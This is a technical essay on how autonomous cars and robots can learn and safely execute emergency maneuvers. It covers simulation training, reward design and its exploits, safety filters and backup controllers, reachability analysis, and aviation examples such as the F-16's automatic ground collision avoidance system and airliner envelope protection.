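A car can also enter an unfamiliar state without taking an unfamiliar action. Mao and colleagues list chance events and outside disturbances, such as wind, among the causes. The policy has not been trained in such states, so it can behave erratically and take the car even further from familiar states. Penalizing unseen actions in recorded states does not directly address this problem.

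In *DiSA-IQL* (2025), researchers trained a soft robot to reach targets on its left and tested it on both sides. Conservative Q-learning succeeded in 33.2% of 500 tests, the lowest rate of the four methods compared. This shows that pessimism in training doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour in unfamiliar situations, though it doesn't show that pessimism caused the failures.

*XQCfD* (2026) makes the policy choose evenly among all actions when it is far from its training data. This gives a robot that is still learning a better starting point for exploration than an arbitrary guess. But choosing a steering angle at random would be dangerous in a car traveling at 72 km/h.

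Correction methods try to return the agent to recorded states. During training, Mao and colleagues add small random changes to recorded states and teach the policy to move from these altered states to recorded states with high value. Their method scored an average of 67.5 across 12 simulated walking and running tasks, compared with 59.1 for conservative Q-learning and 59.6 for an earlier correction method that didn't favour high-value states. It was also more robust when the researchers disturbed the robots' actions during testing.

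*RAD* (2025) instead retrieves good states from the recordings and uses them as targets. When the agent started in unfamiliar states, it was also more robust than the methods it was tested against.

*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) makes the correction while the robot is working. The system uses the policy's internal representation to measure how far the current camera image is from the nearest expert demonstration. If the distance is too large, the system predicts where the planned actions would lead and adjusts them to bring the robot closer to the demonstrations. This raised a real robot's success rate at fitting a belt around two pulleys from 55% to 75%, with 40 trials of each version. In a simulated task where two arms pass a hammer between them, success rose from 68% to 85%.

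These methods suit a robot arm that has drifted slightly off course, but for a car approaching the truck, the nearest familiar state may be the wrong target. A single camera image of a stopped truck 18 m ahead can look much like one of a moving truck that the car is safely following, and the familiar action behind a moving truck is to keep driving. Favouring high-value states would help if the computer rated the clear lane beside the truck as high-value.

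The car also has to get to that lane. Halfway through the swerve, it is moving sideways at several metres per second, which is less familiar than driving straight at the truck. A system that always reduces its distance from the demonstrations over the next few moments would reject the swerve, even though it ends in ordinary driving. Sun and Song acknowledge that their method corrects only short-term, local deviations, and they suggest planning further ahead to recover from larger ones. As it stands, a method like theirs would be more useful for straightening the car out after a swerve than for starting one.

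## Rewarding and learning unusual maneuvers in simulation

A policy trained only on recordings has few examples of swerving to learn from. In a simulator, it can practice swerving repeatedly, even if it crashes. What it learns depends on which emergencies its designers simulate and what they reward.

### Too rare to affect the average

Training usually aims for the highest average reward. Suppose one trip in 100,000 contains an emergency in which a swerve would prevent 70 units of harm. Learning that swerve raises the average by 0.0007 per trip. If braking a little more smoothly at traffic lights adds 0.01 per trip, it raises the average about 14 times as much.

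Rarity also makes it hard to detect what the network should learn. At each training step, the computer uses a batch of examples to estimate which change to the network would raise the average reward. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) analyses the case where only a small share ρ of the examples, the critical ones, contains information about safety. The other examples cancel out on average, but they still add noise. If they are as noisy as the critical ones, including them multiplies the variance of the estimate by at least 1/ρ, which is a million when one example in a million is critical.

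Liu and Feng point out that the computer needs to train on near misses as well as crashes, because it learns by comparing what worked with what didn't.

Nobody can collect these examples by practising on the road. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues, 2026) trained a small racing car's policy in simulation for 48 hours, and the car crashed 15,747 times in that period.

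### Making emergencies common

The obvious remedy is to simulate more emergencies. Waymo (2026) describes a system that generates realistic camera and lidar images of events its cars almost never encounter, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. *RCG* (2025) reports that training against simulated drivers modelled on real crashes raised driving success rates by an average of 9.2%.

A fixed set of emergencies becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) therefore trains a second network, the adversary, to control the surrounding traffic and keep finding the policy's current weaknesses. Ideally, the adversary would choose each traffic movement Y with probability:

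P(Y) ∝ P₀(Y) · exp(−J(Y)/τ)

P₀(Y) is how often the movement occurs in normal traffic, J(Y) is the reward the policy receives when it occurs, and τ sets how strongly the adversary is weighted towards movements that give the policy low reward. Suppose that another car cuts in 1% of the time, and that the policy receives a reward of 0 when this happens and 10 otherwise. With τ = 2, the cut-in appears in 60% of the training scenes. Once the policy receives the same reward in cut-ins as in other scenes, the share of cut-ins falls back to 1%.

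The policy earns least in crashes that nothing could have prevented, so an adversary of this kind can waste training time on hopeless scenes. The policy also learns nothing about swerving from scenes that braking can solve. The most useful scenes are those where swerving prevents a crash and braking doesn't. In the T-junction grid simulated by Arab and colleagues, these made up at least 36% of cases, because the success rate of swerving was 36 percentage points higher than that of braking.

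Simulated emergencies can also be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes biases in how simulated road users behave and move before a crash, and in the mix of crash types. A policy trained on such simulations might learn to avoid drivers who behave unlike real ones.

Even if simulated emergencies are perfectly realistic, a policy trained on too many of them will overreact to alarms. The earlier detector's alarms were right only about 9% of the time because one situation in 1,000 was dangerous. If half the training scenes are dangerous, the same alarms are right 99% of the time, so the policy learns to swerve in response. On the road, it would then swerve needlessly about ten times for every real danger.

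Designers can correct this by weighting each scene by its real frequency divided by its frequency in training. In this example, dangerous scenes get a weight of 0.002 and safe ones a weight of about 2. Emergencies then affect the average only as much as they do on the road, but the computer has thousands of examples from which to learn that small effect.

### Practising on a related task

Racing can teach a car to handle a slide without simulating road emergencies. Ilie and colleagues first trained a policy to get around a track quickly, and it learned to drift on its own. They then trained it to recover from a loss of control on a straight lane, with a reward of 100 for regaining stable driving, a penalty of 50 for leaving the lane, and a small penalty for each time step.

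In simulation, the policy trained on both racing and recovery recovered from 109 of 294 out-of-control states, many of which were impossible to recover from. Racing alone gave 95 recoveries and recovery training alone gave 94. Training the recovery-only policy from more extreme starting states reduced its total to 87, so variety alone does not explain the benefit of racing. A racing car repeatedly enters, holds and leaves slides, and recovery requires leaving a slide.

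The researchers also tested the combined policy on a tenth-scale car, against a standard controller that steers back to a path:

| Starting state | Racing, then recovery training | Path-following controller |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Medium | 28 of 29 | 4 of 30 |
| Hard | 15 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the path-following controller was a weak baseline because it held its speed constant and couldn't brake. Both controllers also relied on a motion-capture system in the room to locate the car.

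### Building a repertoire in advance

A robot can also prepare for surprises by learning many ways to do the same thing. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes a classic example, a six-legged walking robot. Before the robot set out, a computer simulated millions of gaits and sorted them by the share of time each leg touched the ground. Five levels for each leg gave 5⁶, or 15,625, possible combinations. The computer found gaits for about 13,000 of these and kept the fastest one for each.

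The researchers then damaged the robot, for example by removing a leg. Its standard gait slowed to 0.03–0.05 m/s. Without being told what was broken, the robot tried the most promising gait from its collection, measured its speed, and updated its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It stopped when a gait it had tried reached 90% of the best speed it predicted for any gait. Across four kinds of damage, the search took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds, and the robot reached typical speeds of 0.17–0.24 m/s.

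More recent work has addressed some of the method's weaknesses. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) built a repertoire of gaits on a real four-legged robot in five hours, without a simulator. In three of five damage cases, this robot outperformed one that had learned a single gait, though with only two runs per case. Many of the gaits relied on the same legs, so damage to one leg could spoil several of them. A car with ten swerves would have the same problem if all ten needed a dry road.

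A gait can also look good in a short trial and then deteriorate. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, used simulations to predict how each gait would hold up over time. The simulated damaged robot then had up to ten short trials, each starting where the last one ended. This approach reduced the share of very poor final gaits by 27.8 percentage points compared with a method modelled on that of Cully and colleagues.

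A car 18 m from a truck can try only one maneuver, so it needs a reliable prediction for each maneuver in its repertoire to choose correctly. A repertoire still helps, because choosing from a few dozen prepared swerves is much faster than inventing one, and engineers can test each swerve beforehand.

### Dodging oncoming race cars

Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied racing practice to collision avoidance. They trained a small neural network on a simulated track with 15 other race cars. The network receives 170 distance measurements covering the 90 degrees in front of the car, and it controls the throttle and steering but not the brakes.

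One version of the policy learned to overtake cars travelling in its own direction. For the other, the researchers turned the learner around so that it had to dodge oncoming cars. They then put both policies, without further training, on a real tenth-scale car at a model intersection, where another car approached from the right, head-on or from the left. For comparison, they tested a controller that plans by repeated optimization. Each controller had 10 trials per direction at 1 m/s:

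| Collisions avoided | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing controller | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained to overtake in its own direction | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trained against oncoming cars | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The head-on result is promising but uncertain. With only 10 trials, the best policy's 60% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, and the optimizing controller's 10% with a true rate up to about 45%. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The gap between the two trained policies is weaker evidence that practising against oncoming cars helped, because chance would produce one that large more than a third of the time. In the side collisions, the trained policies did better by a single trial in each direction, which is almost no evidence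 of an advantage.

The low speed matters more than the small number of trials. On a path one-tenth the size, a car uses the same share of its grip at 1/√10 of the speed, so 1 m/s corresponds to only about 11 km/h in a full-size car. In the other racing paper, the same group drove its model car around a right-angled corner. The car took almost identical paths at 1 and 3 m/s, and its tyres exceeded their grip only at 5 m/s. The intersection trials therefore tested whether the policy could quickly find a way past another car, not whether it could control a violent swerve.

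Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the optimizing controller's poor head-on result to slow computation. It needed 13.2 milliseconds for each decision, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for the network. But a car at 1 m/s travels only 1.3 cm in that time, so the delay is unlikely to explain nine failures in ten. The controller also used a simplified, linear model of the car and planned only ten steps ahead, so a better version might have closed much of the gap.

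### A reward with no collision penalty

The policy's reward at each step was 5T², where T is the throttle from 0 to 1. There was no penalty for collisions. According to Sivashangaran and colleagues' paper on map-free racing, such a penalty makes a policy overly cautious. Early in training, nearly every attempt to pass close to a wall or another car ends in a crash. If each crash lowers the reward, the policy may learn to keep its distance before it learns to pass safely. In *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same group had found that penalties for collisions and for driving near walls caused excessive wall avoidance.

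Training still discouraged crashes, because a crash ended the run and with it all future reward. Each step's reward counted 1% less than the previous step's, so driving at full throttle indefinitely was worth 5/(1 − 0.99), or 500 points.

The researchers also trained a policy with 1 point subtracted for a collision. It was slightly slower on its training track and completed only one lap of ten on one new track and none on another, while the policy trained without the penalty completed all ten on both. A crash already lost the policy about 500 points, so it's surprising that losing one more made so much difference. The researchers report only one policy for each reward, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training. Ilie and colleagues penalized their racing policy for leaving the track, but it still learned to drift.

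This reward would be dangerous on a public road. The penalty for a crash is the same whether the car scrapes a wall or hits a person. Stopping also earns no reward, so a car facing a blocked road would score higher by accelerating into the obstacle than by waiting. If the road cleared after 500 steps, all the reward from driving on would be worth only about 3 points at the moment of decision, less than the 5 points for one more step at full throttle. This flaw may never appear on a racetrack, where there is nearly always a way past an obstacle.

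### Tricks that work only in the simulator

The second part of the reward subtracts 2 points when the policy swings the steering from one extreme to the other in a single step. A real car cannot reverse its steering that fast, but the simulator allowed it with no ill effect. The group's 2024 policy had learned to exploit this difference, and it drove in zigzags and failed on a real robot.

With the penalty, lap times in simulation stayed the same and the real car steered smoothly. But the penalty applies only when the network's two successive outputs are exactly 1 and −1. In the published formulas, any output beyond 0.36 turns the wheels as far as they go, so alternating between 0.9 and −0.9 would have the same effect without a penalty. The policy apparently didn't learn to do this, but it might have with a longer search.

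Rewarding creative solutions makes this kind of exploitation more likely. Engineers mostly check a simulator against ordinary driving, so its errors tend to be largest for the unusual maneuvers that a creative search tries. Suppose a computer tries 1,000 strange maneuvers and only two would really work. If the simulator wrongly shows success for 1% of the rest, the computer will find about 12 apparent escapes, of which about 10 are false. A longer search with the same simulator doesn't improve that ratio.

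Varying the simulator during training helps rule out some tricks that work only in simulation. Ilie and colleagues fitted 29 properties of their simulated car, including its steering delay, to measurements of the real one. During training they then randomly changed the least certain and most influential properties, typically by about 5%. A trick that needs one exact value of grip stops working under these changes, but a trick that works only because every version of the simulator omits a real effect, such as the steering delay missing from the group's 2024 work, still succeeds in simulation.

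Some reward functions directly reward the unusual action. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *High-Speed Cornering Control and Real-Vehicle Deployment for Autonomous Electric Vehicles*, reward their policy for sliding at a large angle, because racing drivers use such slides to turn quickly. Early in training, this leads the policy to maneuvers it would rarely find by chance. As training continues, they give more weight to finishing the corner safely and quickly. On real electric cars, they added a second controller to correct for errors in the simulation, and the cars completed drifting U-turns and right-angled turns. For an emergency policy, the bonus for sliding should disappear by the end of training, or the car may slide unnecessarily.

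### Lucky gambles and sound decisions

Rewarding only the result gives lucky escapes as much credit as good judgment, although it seems safer. *How to Brake?* (2025), which trains a policy for emergency braking, adds the same fixed bonus to any run that ends without a collision. It also penalizes risk and harsh control.

The tested swerve from the first part has a loss of 30 if the danger is real and 10 if it isn't, compared with 100 and 0 for braking. If the danger is only 5% likely, the expected loss is 11 for swerving and 5 for braking, so the car should brake. But in one such case out of 20 the truck is real and swerving reduces the loss by 70, and rewarding the car for that result reinforces a decision that was bad given the 5% probability.

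Over enough runs, luck averages out, and the policy learns from the other 19 cases to brake. This fails when there are few runs or when designers select runs by outcome. A maneuver that fails 30% of the time has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so if engineers try 20 such maneuvers three times each, about seven will show no failures. If they train only on scenes in which the danger proved real, the training data will omit the 19 needless swerves.

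The alternative is to score the decision, as in the fairer review of real swerves suggested earlier. The simulator replays the scene hundreds of times from the moment the car commits to a maneuver, and the policy's score is the average loss across those replays.

However, a judge, human or model, has to decide which continuations are possible and how likely each one is, using only what the car's sensors had detected. If the judge assumes that pedestrians always stop at the kerb, the policy will learn to swerve close to them. Human reviewers are prone to hindsight bias. A vision-language model that raises alarms in safe scenes would approve too many swerves. A policy trained against any fixed judge will also tend to exploit that judge's mistakes, just as it exploits the simulator's.

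### Paying only for necessary maneuvers

A designer could combine these ideas by paying for an unusual maneuver only when conventional actions would have failed. When the policy starts one, the simulator replays the scene with the maneuver and with each conventional action. Let L_c be the lowest average loss from any conventional action and L_m the average loss from the maneuver. The policy then receives:

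- **L_c − L_m** if L_c is above a limit, say 20, which counts as failure.
- **−5** otherwise, to discourage showing off.

If the truck is certainly real, the tested swerve earns a reward of 100 − 30 = 70. If the truck is 50% likely to be real, the tested swerve earns 50 − 20 = 30. At the same 50% likelihood, the untested swerve from the first part has losses of 85 and 60, which average 72.5. It earns 50 − 72.5 = −22.5, so the policy learns to avoid it. A fixed bonus for acting whenever braking fails would have encouraged the untested swerve.

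The limit makes the policy slightly too cautious. At a danger of 15%, braking has an expected loss of 15 and the tested swerve has 13, so the car should swerve. But a danger of 15% is below the limit, so the policy loses 5 points for swerving.

A more serious weakness is that the bonus depends on how well the simulated car performs the conventional actions. At 72 km/h, a car that brakes at 9.8 m/s² stops in about 20 m, while one that brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 29 m. If the simulated car has the weaker brakes and the real car has the stronger ones, the simulator will reward the policy for swerving around trucks 25 m away, even though the real car could have stopped.

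The policy can also earn more by letting emergencies develop. Suppose it sees the truck edging forward early enough to slow down. If it slows, there is no emergency, no loss and no bonus. If it keeps going and then swerves, it earns a bonus of 70 and loses 30 on average, for a net gain of 40. No published experiment appears to show a driving policy learning to do this, but the reward clearly favours it.

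To remove the incentive to create emergencies, the designer can penalize the policy for increasing danger as well as reward it for reducing danger. Let V be the expected loss if the car takes the best conventional action from now on. The policy gains a point whenever V falls by one and loses a point whenever V rises by one. If the car slows early, V might stay at 1, and the policy would score 0. If the car doesn't slow, V rises from 1 to 100 and the policy loses 99 points. The swerve then lowers V to 30 and the policy gains 70. The total is −29, so the policy no longer benefits from creating the emergency.

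But these gains and losses add up to the starting value of V minus the final loss. The starting value is the same for every policy facing the scene, so subtracting only the final loss would rank the policies in the same order. The bonus can speed up learning by giving credit at the moment of the swerve, but it can't change which policy is best. A bonus that does change the best policy has probably created an incentive like the one to let emergencies develop.

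Another solution is to start each run after the emergency has begun, as Ilie and colleagues did by starting their car out of control. The emergency policy then can't affect how often emergencies happen. A separate policy does the ordinary driving and receives no bonus for escapes.

Even then, a good escape maneuver can encourage risky driving. Suppose that driving faster saves time worth 0.5 per trip but causes an emergency in one more trip per 100. If the car can only brake, the added expected loss is 1, so the faster speed isn't worthwhile. If the car can also swerve, the added expected loss is 0.3, and a policy trained with the swerve available will learn to drive faster. Designers can prevent this by training the ordinary driving policy as if the car could only brake.

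## Backup controllers and fixed limits on action

A car with one policy for ordinary driving and another for emergencies needs a way to choose between them. A safety filter does this many times a second by checking whether the car could still get out of danger after taking the proposed action.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, distinguish between breaking a safety limit now and being bound to break it later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not hit anything, but it can't avoid doing so. They call a state safe only if the machine can stay within its limits from then on. The filter tests for this in four steps:

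1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the vehicle's state after one short time step of that action.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup controller until the vehicle reaches a condition known to be safe, such as standing still.
4. If the simulated path stays clear of every obstacle, the filter permits the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts instead.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, its backup controller brakes at 8 m/s², and the filter checks every 0.1 seconds. Stopping takes 25 m, and one more step at constant speed uses 2 m. With 28 m left, the filter lets the car continue, because another step followed by braking takes only 27 m. At the next check 26 m are left, so the filter switches to the backup controller and the car stops a metre short of the obstacle.

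The policy can be a neural network that is too complex to verify, because the filter doesn't rely on it. Engineers only have to verify the filter, the backup controller and the model used for predictions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this kind of monitoring the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers.

### A filter can block the right maneuver

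The filter guarantees safety only while the world behaves as predicted. When the truck pulls out 18 m ahead, the car is no longer safe.

The outcome depends on the backup controller. If it can only brake, no action passes the test, not even a swerve that would work. In the simulation, the car steers for 0.1 seconds, then brakes and still hits the truck, so the filter rejects the swerve. The real car then brakes and hits the truck at about 25 km/h. If the backup controller also has a tested swerve, the proposed swerve passes.

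*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a more flexible filter from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It calculates the space each road user would occupy, moment by moment, while braking to a stop. When two of these regions are about to overlap, both road users must brake or do something else that reduces the overlap at least as well. A car can therefore swerve away from a vehicle that pushes in from one side, but with vehicles on both sides it has to brake and follow the road.

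Nistér and colleagues warn against counting on other evasive maneuvers, which may fail or endanger someone else. They prove that no collisions occur if every road user obeys the rule, but the proof doesn't cover the truck because its driver didn't obey it.

Adding a swerve to the backup controller also has a drawback, because a filter normally intervenes only when the last escape maneuver is about to become impossible. In the earlier example at 30 m/s, it would intervene 0.9 seconds later than if the car could only brake. The car would then regularly get into situations that only a swerve could resolve. It seems better to interrupt ordinary driving while braking alone is still enough, and to allow the swerve only if it is already too late to brake.

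The filter also needs a rule for handing control back. If it does so as soon as the car looks safe, control can switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched filters, which keep the backup controller active until a separate release condition holds. A swerve needs a latch because the car is still moving sideways if the maneuver is cut off halfway.

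Another option is to blend the two commands. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on a modified F-16 fighter. Their system mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup maneuver, and the backup's weight, λ, rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe region. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the jet within limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

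Blending suits a limit that the aircraft approaches gradually. It is riskier when the aircraft could pass an obstacle on either side, because averaging a left swerve and a right swerve gives a course straight ahead.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

One backup maneuver may fail in simulation when another would work. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead determines whether at least one sequence of control actions would keep the vehicle safe, even under the worst disturbances, such as wind or uneven grip, within limits the designer sets.

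Let h(x) measure the danger in state x, with negative values for safe states and positive values for a broken limit. V(x) is the worst value of h that the vehicle will meet if the controller does the best it can against the worst disturbance:

V(x) = max[h(x), min_u max_d V(x′)]

Here x′ is the next state after control action u and disturbance d. The vehicle can stay safe from x if V(x) is zero or less. The name comes from the differential equation that V satisfies in continuous time.

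For a car heading straight for a wall, the result is the familiar stopping rule that the state is safe if v² is at most 2ad, where v is the car's speed, a is its maximum braking deceleration, and d is the distance to the wall. The calculation is much harder for a sliding car, because describing its forward speed, sideways speed, rotation, and position and heading relative to one obstacle takes six numbers. With 100 values for each, a computer would have to solve the equation for 10¹² states.

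In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead approximated V from recorded driving. Under Tsinghua University's direction, five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a Changan electric car. Mirroring and shifting these recordings produced about 4.4 million samples, and about 35% of the trajectories ended in a collision.

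Their measure of danger combines two margins. One, h₁, is the gap or overlap between the car and the obstacle. The other, h₂, shows how close the car is to losing stability. After scaling them to similar sizes, the researchers combine them as:

h = (1/κ) log(e^(κh₁) + e^(κh₂))

The result is close to the larger, more dangerous of the two margins, so a wide gap can't make up for an imminent spin. With κ = 10, for example, margins of −0.5 and −0.1 give about −0.098.

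The researchers did not use V as a filter. They used it in training, where a policy paid a cost whenever V rose above zero, and an automatic controller adjusted the weight of that cost. The policy only steered, while a separate controller held the speed. In simulation, it had to get around a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead on a slippery road (μ = 0.3) and return to its lane:

| Training method | Avoided the obstacle | Also completed the maneuver |
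|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% |
| Cost based on present danger only | 100% | 70% |
| Simpler adjustment of the cost's weight | 100% | 90% |

The car had no collisions here even without looking ahead, so looking ahead couldn't reduce them. It may have helped the car recover afterwards, but each percentage comes from only ten random seeds, so the gap between 70% and 100% could be due to chance.

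The researchers then put the policy in the real car, with its electronic stability control off, and drove at the obstacle at about 15 m/s. Stopping at that speed takes about 38 m with μ = 0.3, so braking alone would have been marginal at best. They compared the policy with a conventional planner:

| Peak value | Learned policy | Conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed of the car body | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
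| Rate of rotation | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Steering angle | 5.0° | 11.3° |
| Reachability value V (lower is safer) | −0.031 | −0.022 |

Both controllers avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy used less than half as much steering as the other. This suggests that a better emergency controller may need a less drastic maneuver. However, this was a single comparison with a stationary obstacle, and comparing the controllers on V is partly circular because the policy was trained to keep V low.

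### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best-proven example of a drastic automatic maneuver is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force introduced on F-16s in late 2014. Violent turns can make a fighter pilot lose consciousness or become disoriented, and the jet may then fly into the ground even though it is working properly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

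The system continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it started its recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the path is about to touch the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The recovery is always the same, so engineers could test it thoroughly and pilots know what to expect.

If the speed stays constant at V and the wings produce n times the aircraft's weight in lift, pulling out of a dive at angle γ takes a height of:

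(V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

At 200 m/s in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull takes about 290 m, not counting the time needed to roll level.

The designers had to decide how long the system should wait before starting a recovery. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example above, the jet loses about another 210 m in that time.

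The requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions was the system's purpose, but it came last because a false alarm could have defeated that purpose. One pilot told researchers that a single needless recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it at any time. It also stays inactive if a part it depends on has failed, because a navigation fault might otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

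"Do no harm" also applies to the recovery itself. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) criticises earlier research for omitting measures to keep the aircraft from stalling while it avoids a collision.

In testing, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In one of these cases, in May 2016, a student passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system pulled it up. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance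 system* (2026).

The decision rule from the first part would allow this maneuver even if a crash were fairly unlikely, because a needless pull-up usually does little harm and a crash is nearly always fatal. The designers could still have the computer wait, because the recovery works just as well until shortly before the deadline, when there is little doubt about the danger. The ground doesn't move, the computer has a map of it, and the sky above is usually empty, while a car that needs to swerve has none of these advantages.

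Aircraft with several escape maneuvers can use a rule called "last man standing". As the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details* explains, the system waits until every maneuver is about to stop working, then flies the one that works longest. This would be a poor rule for a fast car, because it would wait until it was too late to brake, then swerve.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in charge until the last moment. Airliners with electronic flight controls can limit the pilot's commands throughout the flight, a feature called envelope protection.

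Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g with its flaps up, even if the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back. Boeing's 777 has soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines Flight 006. In February 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The crew lost control, and the aircraft rolled into a steep dive. They recovered at about 9,500 feet, after loads of around 5 g, twice what an Airbus-style limit would have allowed. The loads bent the wings and tore away parts of the tail, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco.

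The limit would not necessarily have been fatal. By the formula above, pulling out of a vertical dive at 250 m/s takes about 1.4 km at a steady 5 g and 3.3 km at 2.5 g. The extra 1.9 km is less than the 2.9 km of altitude the crew had left, but they didn't hold 5 g throughout, and the speed would have changed. Airbus has argued that its protections would have stopped the aircraft from falling into the dive. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, so the limits might have mattered more before the dive than during it.

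US Airways Flight 1549 shows how a hard limit can both help and restrict a pilot. The Airbus A320 landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after losing thrust in both engines, and everyone on board survived. Just before touchdown, the captain flared, pulling the stick fully back to raise the nose and slow the descent. The NTSB found that the flight software's protections let him do this without risking a stall. But the software also softened his commands, so the nose rose less than the stall limit alone would have allowed. The aircraft hit the water descending at about 3.8 m/s, which damaged the rear fuselage. The NTSB attributed the difficulty of the flare mainly to low airspeed.

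A hard limit at the stall angle is easier to justify than one at 2.5 g. A wing produces less lift past the stall angle, so a pilot who needs lift gains nothing by exceeding it. Exceeding 2.5 g risks structural damage, but it still lets the aircraft turn more tightly, and some damage may be preferable to a crash.

Cars also have both kinds of limit. Turning the front wheels past the angle of peak grip usually reduces the sideways force, so a hard limit there rarely prevents a useful maneuver. Uber's cap on how quickly its test car could increase its braking did prevent one, since harder braking would have reduced the speed of the crash in Tempe.

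An override also protects against errors by the automatic system, but it is of limited use if a person has only seconds to recognise the fault. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed their noses down. The pilots could counteract the software, but its commands kept returning and they did not regain control. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research organisation, lists pilots' insistence on final authority among the issues in fitting automatic ground-collision avoidance to airliners.

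In a driverless car, nobody can override a soft limit by pulling harder on the controls. The nearest equivalent is a rule that lets the policy exceed the limit when the evidence of danger is stronger.

### When the standard fallback does harm

A minimal risk maneuver is usually a stop, either in the lane or at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023, such a maneuver injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A car driven by a human hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m at up to 11 km/h.

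The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and its standard response to a side impact was to clear the lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs but that the software did not track her correctly. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the cars would stay where they were after similar crashes.

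Pulling over is a mild, conventional maneuver and is usually safer than blocking traffic. Here it caused harm because the software chose it without determining where the woman was. A car needs to estimate the danger of a fallback maneuver just as it does for a swerve, particularly after a collision, when its model of the scene may be wrong and its sensors may be damaged.

For a walking robot, even a complete stop can be dangerous. The simplest emergency stop on an industrial machine cuts power to the motors. This brings a wheeled robot to rest, but it makes a standing humanoid fall. If the humanoid weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, the fall releases about 530 J, enough to injure someone beside it.

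A gentler option is to sit or kneel before cutting the power. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot offers both this and an immediate power cut. But sitting down takes time and needs a working controller, so it may not help if the controller has failed. SafeFall suggests a third option for when a fall is unavoidable. Its robot learned to land on its sturdier parts, though that also needs power. A robot working near people probably needs all three options and a way to test its own condition so it can choose among them.

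### A weak backup can be worse than none

A backup controller that usually works can still do more harm than good. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, trained simulated robots to walk while a separate controller tried to save them whenever they strayed too far from an upright position. They tested three such backups on a two-legged walker. First, they collected 200 situations in which 88–97% of the walkers would soon fall without help, and measured how often each backup could return the walker to safety. They then used each backup throughout training, with ten runs for each version:

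| Share of walkers the backup could save | Average falls during training | Final task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
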